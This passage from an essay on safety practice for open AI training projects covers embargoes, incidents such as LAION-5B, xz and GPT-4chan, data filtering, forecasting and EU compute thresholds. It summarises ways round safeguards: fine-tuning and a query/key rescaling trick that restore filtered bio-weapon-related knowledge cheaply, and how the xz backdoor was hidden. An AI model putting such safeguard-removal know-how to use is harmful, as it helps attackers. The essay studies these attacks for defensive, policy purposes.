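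2. Danger scores go to the testers and the panel. The project releases a checkpoint only after its tests are complete and the panel has seen the results.
3. If the run pauses, the project announces within a day that the pause is for safety.
4. The project publishes the score and the panel's written reason within ten days, or immediately if they leak.
5. The panel can keep the elicitation method, the test questions and the checkpoint private for longer, but it must publish a list of what it is withholding and why, and review the list every month.

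The ten-day limit is shorter than the one on linux-distros. It also leaves at least four days for public argument before a 14-day pause called by panel members could end automatically. If the panel needs longer to confirm a result, it can publish the score with a warning that it is uncertain.

Attackers could learn from the third step that the model may be worth having, but they would probably infer this anyway from seeing the loss curve stop. Under the second step, they couldn't download the checkpoint that caused the alarm, though they could still get earlier ones. If an outsider discovered the same ability in an earlier checkpoint, the project's rules wouldn't prevent them from posting about it, just as PHP's embargo didn't bind the user who revealed the flaws on Hacker News.

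## How do open projects handle incidents?

An incident is something that has already gone wrong in a project's data, code, model or hosting. An embargo helps only while few people know about a danger, and a project may learn of a fault only after many people have copied the affected files. Open projects have handled some incidents quickly and well, but how much they could still repair depended mostly on who already had copies.

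### Data: LAION-5B

LAION is a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. Its LAION-5B dataset listed more than 5.8 billion images on the public web, with a link and a short text for each. LAION did not distribute the images, so developers had to download them from the links. Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, was trained on parts of the dataset.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. His methods included comparing hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file, with those of known abuse images to find exact or slightly altered copies. He also searched for images that resembled the ones he had found. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 cases, according to the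 news site 404 Media.

The illegal links stayed in the dataset for more than a year, although LAION had filtered the links before publishing them and anyone could inspect the result. Thiel told Fortune (2023) he had the impression that AI enthusiasts without much experience of child-safety measures had built the dataset. He could check it because it was open, but openness did not ensure that someone with the right expertise would do so early.

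LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day it learned of the report. It also removed the derived datasets it knew about and urged everyone else to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2023) said in a statement that day that European privacy law required the data to be deleted immediately, a point it had discussed with Hamburg's data protection commissioner.

Bloomberg journalists had given LAION the warning one day before publication. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complains that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months and should have told the project before the press. The complaint is fair, because LAION needed less than a day to take the dataset down, so an earlier private warning would have been little trouble for Stanford.

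The repair took much longer. LAION could not lawfully look through the suspected images, so it asked child-protection organizations for their lists of hashes. It could use these lists only because it had computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the images behind the links. The table shows the matches from each list.

| Date in 2024 | Source of the list | Hashes | Matches |
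|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, fuller list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The lists overlapped, and together they matched 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and argues that claims of many thousands are therefore false. But the Stanford study had concluded that anyone who held the dataset with its images, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that child-protection groups already knew about, because a hash list cannot match an image that nobody has reported. The true number may be higher.

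LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the takedown. LAION removed far more than the 2,236 links. One edition leaves out about 65 million entries that software had rated as very likely explicit and whose text contained suspicious keywords, and a stricter edition leaves out 176 million. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to private information about children, although it could not confirm a problem with many of them.

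Removing so many links also made it safer to publish the repaired dataset. People with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing. The suspected links are mixed in with millions of other removed links, so the comparison doesn't give anyone a short list of places to find abuse images. LAION published its dates, methods and totals in the same account, but not the links.

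LAION could not force anyone to clean an old copy of the dataset, and it had no control over models that developers had already trained. When the new dataset came out, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An old version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images, remained easy to get until that week, when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

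### Code: xz Utils

xz Utils is a file compression package included in many versions of Linux. In early 2024, someone who could change its code and publish its releases deliberately added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

Andres Freund, a programmer, noticed that logging in to a test version of Debian had become slow when he used ssh, the standard program for remote login. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and used a surprising amount of processing power. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also giving warnings. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says he isn't a security researcher, and he first assumed that the fault was Debian's.

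The attacker had hidden most of the backdoor in the public code repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression software. The instruction that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors use to build their own versions, so reading all the code in the repository would not have revealed that instruction.

The activated backdoor then installed itself only during builds of Debian or Red Hat types of packages for a common kind of processor, and it was designed to avoid some debugging tools. Normally ssh doesn't use xz, but Debian and several other distributors had modified ssh in a way that made it load part of xz. This let the backdoor replace a function that ssh calls when it checks a user's key.

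Openness helped the attacker in several ways. The distributors' changes to ssh were public, so the attacker could see that xz offered a route into ssh. When the backdoor caused errors, the attacker could discuss supposed fixes on public mailing lists. And people expect a compression project to contain odd binary files, so two more attracted no attention.

Openness also helped Freund, who could compare the archives with the repository, trace the slow step to a particular piece of code, and see from the public history that somebody had adjusted the backdoor over several weeks. Others could check his work and add to it. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to find affected computers.

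Freund, however, became suspicious because of a half-second delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Openness let him confirm quickly that something was wrong, but it was mostly luck that he went looking.

Freund would normally have contacted the project first, but that was unsafe because one of its people seemed to be responsible. He sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team, then told the private mailing list that Linux distributors share. One of the distributors informed the US government's cybersecurity agency. Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024 and acknowledged later that day that private comments had improved the wording. He included technical details, the injected code and a detection script. Debian, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora issued advisories or updates, according to Linux Compatible.

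Most Linux users never had the backdoor, because few stable versions of Linux included the releases that contained it. Users who had installed those releases could replace them. It was harder to restore trust in the attacker's other work. When another reader asked which releases were safe, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the key for signing releases and could have altered older archives too. Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of changes to the Linux kernel that involved the same person.

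GitHub disabled the xz repository, which broke the links to Freund's evidence. Patrakov (2024) had to replace them with links to a copy on another site. Removing a dangerous file can protect users, but investigators still need access to it.

An AI checkpoint is more like the release archive than the repository. People download a finished file, and they can't tell from the public training code whether someone altered the weights before uploading them. They probably wouldn't notice a half-second delay either, because changing the weights doesn't normally make a model slower.

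### Hosting: GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the company Hugging Face had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan, a model whose maker saw nothing to fix. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, had made it by adapting an open language model, GPT-J, using posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other hatred. Bots running the model posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on that board within a few days. Kilcher released a video about the experiment on 3 June, and he made the model's weights available on Hugging Face.

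Critics noticed within hours. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, publicly alerted a Hugging Face researcher that day. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered text. Oakden-Rayner proposed there that researchers apply for access to the model, as they do for sensitive medical data. She later received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. A private place to report problems would spare people some of this abuse.

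Kilcher asked his critics to name one concrete harm that other free models could not also cause. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, answers it reasonably. Someone else could have built a hateful bot from GPT-J, but Kilcher had already done the training and shown that it worked.

Hugging Face's chief executive said in the same public discussion that, after much internal debate, the company had left the model available for download but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. He pointed out that Kilcher had documented the model's problems, and thought researchers could learn from it, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The Gradient argued that the result was unconvincing because all the models in question did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test,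 so GPT-4chan may simply have been more random.

Several people urged the company to block downloads until it had a way to restrict them. Instead, the company hurried to finish a "gate", which makes users request access, and put the model behind it. Soon afterwards it disabled access entirely, apparently less than three weeks after the video appeared.

By 6 June, three days after the video, one critic had reported more than 1,000 downloads, and the total was just over 1,400 when Hugging Face removed the model. Most of the downloads therefore took place while the company was still debating. One user in the discussion posted the addresses of copies on other sites. A temporary block on the first day would have kept the number of copies much lower, and the company could have lifted it if the debate had ended in Kilcher's favour.

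It would have been even better to limit access before the release. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, when the gate was not ready, and Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. Kilcher could also have given the weights only to researchers who emailed him, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations.

Hugging Face controlled the page, which was enough to change what happened next, but this was a poor substitute for a decision by the model's maker. Hugging Face could act only on its own copy and had no existing rule for the case.

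### Training: Marin's unstable 32B run

The repeated jumps in the loss during training of Marin's 32B model were easier to repair, because they happened before people depended on the weights. The team's search for the cause is a good example of how to diagnose a fault in public.

The Marin team was already measuring the size of the model's calculated corrections, or gradients. It was normally about 0.2, and often rose much higher just before the loss jumped. At step 56,400, the team lowered the maximum allowed size from 1.0 to 0.2, with little effect. They then found that the optimizer's changes to the weights grew abnormally large even before the gradients did. From step 72,200, they reduced any change more than two standard deviations above the recent average. The team admits that they accidentally switched this protection off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000, which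 may have made the problem worse.

Around step 80,000 the loss jumped and, instead of recovering as it always had before, settled at a slightly higher level, which suggested lasting damage. Rebuilding the optimizer state, the first attempted fix, kept the run stable for only a few thousand steps. Switching to Muon, a different optimizer, also failed, so the optimizer was probably not the cause. The remaining possibility was the model's structure, particularly its attention layers, which relate each word to the others. Adding QK-Norm, which rescales values inside those layers, finally worked.

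Marin started an unusually frank public explanation on 25 June 2025 and edited it until October. The team had known about QK-Norm but had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it, because earlier trials had run smoothly without it. The team also writes that while some onlookers were predicting failure, people it trusted said privately that the run was probably fine. That reassurance turned out to be wrong. In a safety incident, a team would be even more tempted to believe the more reassuring advice.

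The short test runs used about 20 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the number used to train the finished model. The team discarded those runs and lost little else. The rollback worked this well only because the damage was limited to files that Marin controlled.

Before BigScience trained BLOOM, its 104B-parameter trial model repeatedly became unstable, according to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*. The team blamed poor data and the format used to store numbers. For the full model, they changed both and added another stabilizing layer. That run had one loss spike and recovered within 200 steps.

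The Marin team published a predicted loss before its 535B run, which made faults easier to detect because both the team and outsiders could see when the run departed from the prediction. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions and going "almost boringly well". Nobody has a comparable forecast for most dangerous capabilities.

### Do model communities respond together?

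In the xz case, a group of strangers quickly divided up the work of analysis and repair. The best evidence on the habits of people who use open models suggests that most models don't have a group like this ready to help.

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers the public discussions of about 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Discussion of a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Even models with longer discussions lost most of their activity within about 50 days, and the decline was usually steeper when more people had taken part.

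Users often move to a new model together. Choksi and colleagues studied people who run models with MLX, Apple's machine learning software for its own chips, and found that their comments rose sharply with each new release and then shifted to the next one. Such a group can last for years without looking after any particular model.

Open-source software projects tend to keep contributors longer than open model projects do, because contributors can repair and improve the same code. If they dislike how the owners respond to a problem, they can start a fork and take others with them. Outsiders can't easily repair a finished model, so most of the changes they propose are to its documentation. Threatening to fork is also less effective when users are about to leave anyway.

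These habits would be a serious weakness in a case like LAION-5B, where the fault came to light more than a year after the dataset was assembled, long after discussion of a typical model would have ended. They matter less in a case like GPT-4chan, which drew dozens of critics while interest was at its highest.

Users can also organize against a restriction. Meta's Llama 3 requires people to accept its terms and share personal details before they download it. In long discussions about refused access requests, some users directed others to copies uploaded elsewhere. Users did the same in the GPT-4chan discussion. A community that acts together may therefore make a dangerous model harder to withdraw.

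The study is limited evidence about incidents because it measures how much people talk and contribute, not what they do in an emergency. Its averages include a huge number of models that hardly anyone uses. The study also notes that much of EleutherAI's community works on Discord, outside its data. Lasting groups can form, as one did around Geneformer, a model for studying genes. Its maintainer answered requests about data and methods, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes.

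Open development probably does better during training than these figures suggest, because people can still influence the result. For example, Marin's onlookers could help when the loss was spiking. After training ends, the project can't count on the same people to come back, so it has to assign some responsibilities in advance.

### Who needs to be ready

Every project needs a named person who receives private reports. LAION had to learn of its problem from a journalist. The project should also name an outside contact, perhaps at the organization that hosts its files, for cases like xz in which the usual contact may have caused the problem.

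Someone must be able to take a file offline without waiting for a meeting. The 24-hour stop in the specimen rule for training runs would work here too, letting one person hide a checkpoint or dataset for a day while others decided whether to keep it offline. If Hugging Face had used such a rule for GPT-4chan, it could have held its internal debate with far fewer copies in circulation.

Someone other than the person who publishes a file should also check it. For code, they can rebuild the release from the repository and compare the result with the published version. For a checkpoint, they can at least confirm that the published file is the one the training run saved. They can also lead the investigation of an incident, provided they had no part in causing it.

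Some incidents need specialists a project can't employ. LAION was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation when it withdrew its dataset, but it had to start a new partnership with the Canadian center. The center's list later produced about 60 times as many matches as the British lists. A project that tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks should find its outside experts before training begins.

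Somebody also has to preserve the evidence and keep a list of known copies and derived models, with contact details for the people who run them. GitHub's removal of the xz repository shows why investigators need a protected copy. A list of derived models would have helped LAION warn the makers of image generators directly. Many downloaders would be missing from the list, but it would probably include the companies with the most users.

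Finally, someone should write a public account of the incident, including the project's own mistakes, while people still remember it, as Marin's team did. Marin had one full-time engineer when its 32B run failed. A project that small would have to borrow people for most of these jobs from its host, its funder or a university, and it would need their agreement before an incident.

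## Which safety measures work without secrecy?

Many precautions AI companies take depend on keeping something hidden, usually the weights. A project developed in public needs precautions that still work when a hostile reader knows all about them. The table sorts the main precautions by what has to stay private.

| Measure | What has to stay private | What happens once everyone can see it |
|---|---|---|
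| Filtering hazardous text out of the training data | Nothing, though the removed text is better left unpublished | Still works, and outsiders can look for gaps |
| Forecasting the model's performance before launch | Nothing | Works better, because nobody can quietly revise the forecast |
| Written pause triggers | The test questions | Mostly works, but developers know which score to avoid |
| Releasing checkpoints late | Recent weights, for a time | Fails if somebody leaks or steals the weights |
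| Held-out tests of dangerous capabilities | The questions | Fails, because developers can train on them |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | The weights | Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals |
| Access controls and usage monitoring | The weights | Fails completely |

### Filtering the training data

A model learns little about a subject that is missing from its training data, so a project can try to remove hazardous text before the run starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, when other public studies had used fewer than 2 billion. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full text for some models and a filtered version for others. (Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI is not the O'Brien who proposed the early-warning system for dual-use capabilities.)

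The team wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. For safety, they used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

The full filter has two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the main dataset, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained to tell hazardous documents from ordinary biology, then checked the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had flagged. This removed a lot of harmless text. In the data for the final stage of training, the classifier would have kept almost half of what the word list rejected.

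Filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' general abilities. Their scores on the hazardous subjects fell to about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and fell less when they could compare the options. The team had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or further training, the filtered models on biology papers. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had generally failed within several hundred steps. But the attack took only 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two H200 chips), which would cost about $100 at the late-November price of an H100, a slightly older chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the cost of computing would not stop an attacker, but suggest that the need for good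 data might, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They don't know how much of that effort an attacker would need.

Filtering training data doesn't help when the prompt supplies the missing information. Filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when given passages that contained the answers. Someone could exploit this by connecting the model to a search engine, although that person could also search without the model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, did prevent the models from using such passages. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

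O'Brien and colleagues think the method works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is probably hard to filter out, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. The data for Marin's 535B run included a lot of code, and a filter could hardly remove the ability to attack software without making the model a worse programmer.

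*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the claim that filtered models resist fine-tuning, using the models that O'Brien's team had published. In a model's attention layers, one set of weights produces "queries" and another produces "keys", and the model multiplies the two together. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged, but further training then changes the weights at different speeds. The table gives the average results of three attacks of 293 steps each.

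| Model | α | Accuracy on the questions used in the attack | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the attack questions, and it made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues therefore call the original result an artifact of how the team happened to represent the model, which goes a little too far. On the other questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three attacks this may be chance. The original attacks also lasted far longer. But a project should plan for the faster attack, because rescaling takes one pass through the weights and an attacker can choose whichever α works best.

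Filtering may protect better when combined with adjustments to the weights during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also regularly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the data was only filtered. The method needs testing against rescaling before anyone relies on that figure. Using it would also be awkward for an open project, which would have to keep a collection of hazardous text to train against.

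Developers of AI models for biology already rely on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes. The computation needed for such retraining may be falling. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, a genome model developed on Marin's platform, rivals the largest Evo 2 with about 1,980 times less training computation.

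The same paper on protein models cites an encouraging result from language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. Marin's 535B model is about 300 times the size of the largest of these.

People can use a published filter to find hazardous documents. O'Brien's team withheld the text it had removed but released the filtering code. Since the original web data was public, anyone could run the code and keep whatever it rejected. This would save an attacker some searching but reveal nothing that wasn't already online.

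Publishing a filter also partly addresses a different objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can suppress information somebody merely dislikes, and that filtering a public dataset also affects models that other people train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. If the filter is public, those people can at least see what is missing.

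### Forecasting before launch

Marin predicts a large model's loss by training a ladder of small ones. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one such model, outlines the method. For each of several computing budgets, the team trains models of different sizes and finds the size that gives the lowest loss. It then fits a curve through those results and extends it to the size of the planned run. The usual form of such a curve is

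L(C) = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the number of operations, and E is a floor that no amount of computing removes. The small runs determine E, A and α (which has nothing to do with the scale factor above). Suppose every tenfold increase in computing cuts the part of the loss above the floor by a fifth. If that part is 0.80 for the largest small model, it should be 0.46 for a run 300 times bigger.

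Marin based its forecast for the 535B run on models 300 times smaller. One of these takes about a third of 1% of the large run's computing, so the whole set of small models should use roughly 1%. In an earlier series called Delphi, Marin used this method to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights to within 0.2%. Dial reports that Snowball and the 129B model both finished within 1% of their targets.

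These are forecasts of loss, and a model could gain a dangerous capability without its loss departing noticeably from the forecast. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand concerns a dangerous subject, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, a huge improvement. The average would fall by only 0.001. For the 129B model, whose predicted loss was 2.252, that is 0.04%, too small to notice in a forecast accurate to within 1%. The loss also depends on the choice of text. Snowball's training data had more code, which is easier to predict, so Dial warns against comparing Snowball's loss directly with the 129B model's.

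Abilities can also emerge suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task has ten steps and the model completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. Marin noticed a similar effect in its ladder: below about 10²¹ FLOP, scores on standard tests stayed near chance even as the models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities.

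Data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to what a model can do. The company published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Over those years, AI went from completing short pieces of code to carrying out long programming tasks. Much of that progress probably came from post-training, which a forecast of pretraining loss leaves out. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster, but nobody can tell from that alone what the newer models will be able to do.

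A project could also test the ladder's small models on dangerous subjects to forecast how the large model will score. Marin already forecasts scores on three ordinary tests, including MMLU, in two steps. It first predicts how much probability the large model will give to the right answers, then uses a collection of other developers' models to estimate what test score usually goes with that probability. A project could apply the same steps to WMDP-Bio or a similar test and compare the forecast with its stopping score. If the forecast came close to the stopping score, the team could filter more data, shrink the model or book outside testers before using most of its computing budget. It could also train a few of the small models on unfiltered data to check whether the filter works.

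The forecast would have to be a range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 39% better on average than conventional curves did, partly by using details that the average loss hides. But its ranges, which should have contained 80% of the results, contained 74.9%. For a dangerous capability, a project needs to know the top of the range, which is the most the model might be able to do. Open Athena called its forecast for the 535B run a lower bound, because the team expected to improve the model along the way.

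The ladder would probably work better for factual knowledge than for complicated tasks. O'Brien's unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio after training with about 2.3×10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the 535B run, though that score is barely better than picking the longest answer. If the test were breaking into a company's network, every model on the ladder would probably fail, and the team would have nothing to extrapolate from.

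### Publishing checkpoints late

If Marin had published its logs immediately but held back each checkpoint of the 535B run for two weeks of testing, the public weights would have been about 3.2 trillion tokens behind, or 17.5% of the run. Anyone who wanted to continue the run from those weights after a pause would have had to repeat that part.

Delaying the release of checkpoints gives up some openness. Researchers who study how abilities develop during training would have to wait. Onlookers could see that the loss was spiking, but until the checkpoint came out they couldn't examine the weights for the cause or check the project's test results. The project itself would probably lose little, since Marin's onlookers were able to recommend a remedy for the 32B run's spikes from its public plots.

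Somebody has to guard the unreleased weights. The engineers who operate the run can already copy them, so the simplest arrangement is to keep the weights in the project's own storage and limit access to a short, published list of people. Testers could work on the project's machines instead of taking copies, and safety panel members need to see only the results, not the weights. A volunteer project may find even this difficult, given that Anthropic, with far more money and staff, delayed a run partly to improve the security of its weights. But a project that plans to publish its weights in two weeks has to protect them only until then, unless a test goes badly.

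The same approach can continue after training. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that developers should widen access in stages. A developer might first let people use a model through a monitored service, then let them fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. The stages have to be short, since defenders learn little from a model that is already out of date.

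Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do, and gave four outside organizations early access. One of these, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The outside testing makes this conclusion more credible, though the company made the final judgment itself.

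### Tests that have to stay secret

A test of dangerous capabilities is reliable only if the developer hasn't trained on the questions. Open projects are at particular risk of doing so because anything in their public repositories can end up in their training data by accident. But if nobody outside can see the test, the testers could replace a hard question with an easy one after a bad result.

A cryptographic hash, a stricter kind of the file codes used to check LAION-5B, offers a way around this. With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing one letter in the file changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code or to work backward from the code to the file. Testers could use it as follows:

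1. Before the run, they put the questions, the scoring rules and the stopping score in a file, and add a long random number.
2. They publish the file's hash.
3. They test each checkpoint and publish the score.
4. When the test is no longer needed, they publish the file, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches.

Without the random number, someone who suspected that the file contained a particular set of known questions could hash that set and check for a match.

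A matching hash proves that the testers fixed the test in advance, but not that it was a good test or that they ran it properly. They could also publish hashes for five tests and later reveal only the easiest. The project should therefore announce how many tests there are and eventually publish them all. Hashes also help when the project delays a checkpoint's release. If it publishes the hash on the day it saves the file, outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the weights before release.

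Once the questions are public, the testers can't use them again. To keep most of them reusable, the testers could hash each question separately and reveal only a random sample. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of missing every faulty one (0.9³⁰). Someone other than the testers should choose the sample, and only after the scores are out.

Samples like this matter because secrecy also hides honest mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found the longest-answer problem in WMDP-Bio because the questions were public. The same fault in a private test might go unnoticed for years.

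An outside evaluator could keep the test questions from the project. This is easier with open weights than with a closed model, because the evaluator can download the weights and run the test in private. An evaluator who tests a company's closed model usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could record them.

If a project wants a checkpoint tested before it is published, either the evaluator gets the weights early and has to protect them, or the project runs the test itself and sees the questions. Sending the weights is probably better if the evaluator is an established organization with good security. The evaluator's copy adds no risk once the checkpoint is public, while the project could misuse the questions for as long as the test is in use.

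### What an open project gives up

A company that keeps its weights can watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. A project loses these controls when it publishes the weights. It can offer a monitored version on its own website, but attackers will run their own copies.

Closed companies can also give different people different models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the fully capable model by training the missing knowledge back into the filtered one, which the paper considers reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues propose letting only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge.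 An open project could publish the filtered model, but it would have to keep the fully capable model or the database private. Biologists with good reasons to want the missing knowledge would therefore have to do without it or add it themselves.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that openness makes AI safer. In his view, restrictions would concentrate a powerful technology in a few companies and governments, while open access would let many more people find problems and build defences. Responding to this kind of argument the same year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had served software well but thought some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Faults in a released model are harder to fix than faults in software, and developers can get many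 of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers controlled access.

The dispute over filtering is some of the best recent evidence for Howard's side. O'Brien's team published its models, and about a year later independent researchers used them to find a serious weakness in its main claim. Nobody could do the same for the large companies. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Even limited disclosure can help, as when OpenAI published its loss figures and outsiders analyzed the change of pace. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) argues more broadly, from the field's history, that shared data, code and tests drove progress in machine learning and also made reasonable auditing possible.

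The strongest evidence for Seger's side comes from cybersecurity. Thinking Machines, which has a strong commercial interest in defending open weights, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use an equally skilled open model to repair their software, but attackers could use it against any system not yet repaired. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect uncertain and concludes that indiscriminate release isn't safe.

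There may not be much time to settle the matter. O'Brien and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, say open-weight models tend to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that still holds, models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview would become available to download between October 2026 and April 2027. One cautious project could do little to prevent this. Lambert (2026) lists four key open-weight releases between February and August 2026 in *Open Language Models*, all from two Chinese companies.

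Scrutiny has exposed a weak safeguard, but it hasn't protected anyone from a capable model that works as intended. Howard's argument for openness is therefore most convincing for code, data, filters, forecasts and models weaker than the ones people can already download. Seger's argument is stronger for the weights of a model that would be the best available at something dangerous. Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball is well behind the best open-weight models of its size, so for now the argument for openness applies to nearly everything Marin publishes. If a later model became the best available at something dangerous, Marin would have good reason to withhold that model's weights while continuing to publish the rest of its work.

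## Who answers to the law for a community's training run?

Open Athena, the non-profit that announced Marin's 535B run and employs the full-time engineers, is probably legally responsible for it. It has few legal duties so far, because the run used too little computing power to trigger the strictest rules in Europe or the United States. Even those rules don't expressly require a developer to stop training when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

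### Counting the operations

Lawmakers use the number of operations in training as a rough guide to what a model may be able to do, partly because developers can estimate it in advance. The main European rules are in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

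For many large models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The formula is for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Marin's mixture of experts doesn't, so entering all 535 billion weights would give a misleading 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's general method counts the operations the computers actually perform, so only the 23 billion active weights matter:

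6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion ≈ 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP

This is close to the announced figure of 2.7×10²⁴. The Commission allows a 30% error, which would not move the run across any of the limits below.

| Limit (FLOP) | What it triggers | Marin's 535B run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose | About 27 times the limit |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk | About 27% of the limit |
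| 10²⁶ | California's and New York's rules for the largest models | About 2.7% of the limit |

The EU total also includes post-training, but Marin would need to use about 2.7 times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining to reach 10²⁵ operations. Developers must count the compute they use to generate synthetic training text, even text they discard, unless the text is publicly accessible, an exception that favors open projects. Developers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge.

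Marin's next large model could easily cross the EU limit, since a fourfold increase would be enough and the last one was about 27-fold.

### Who is the provider?

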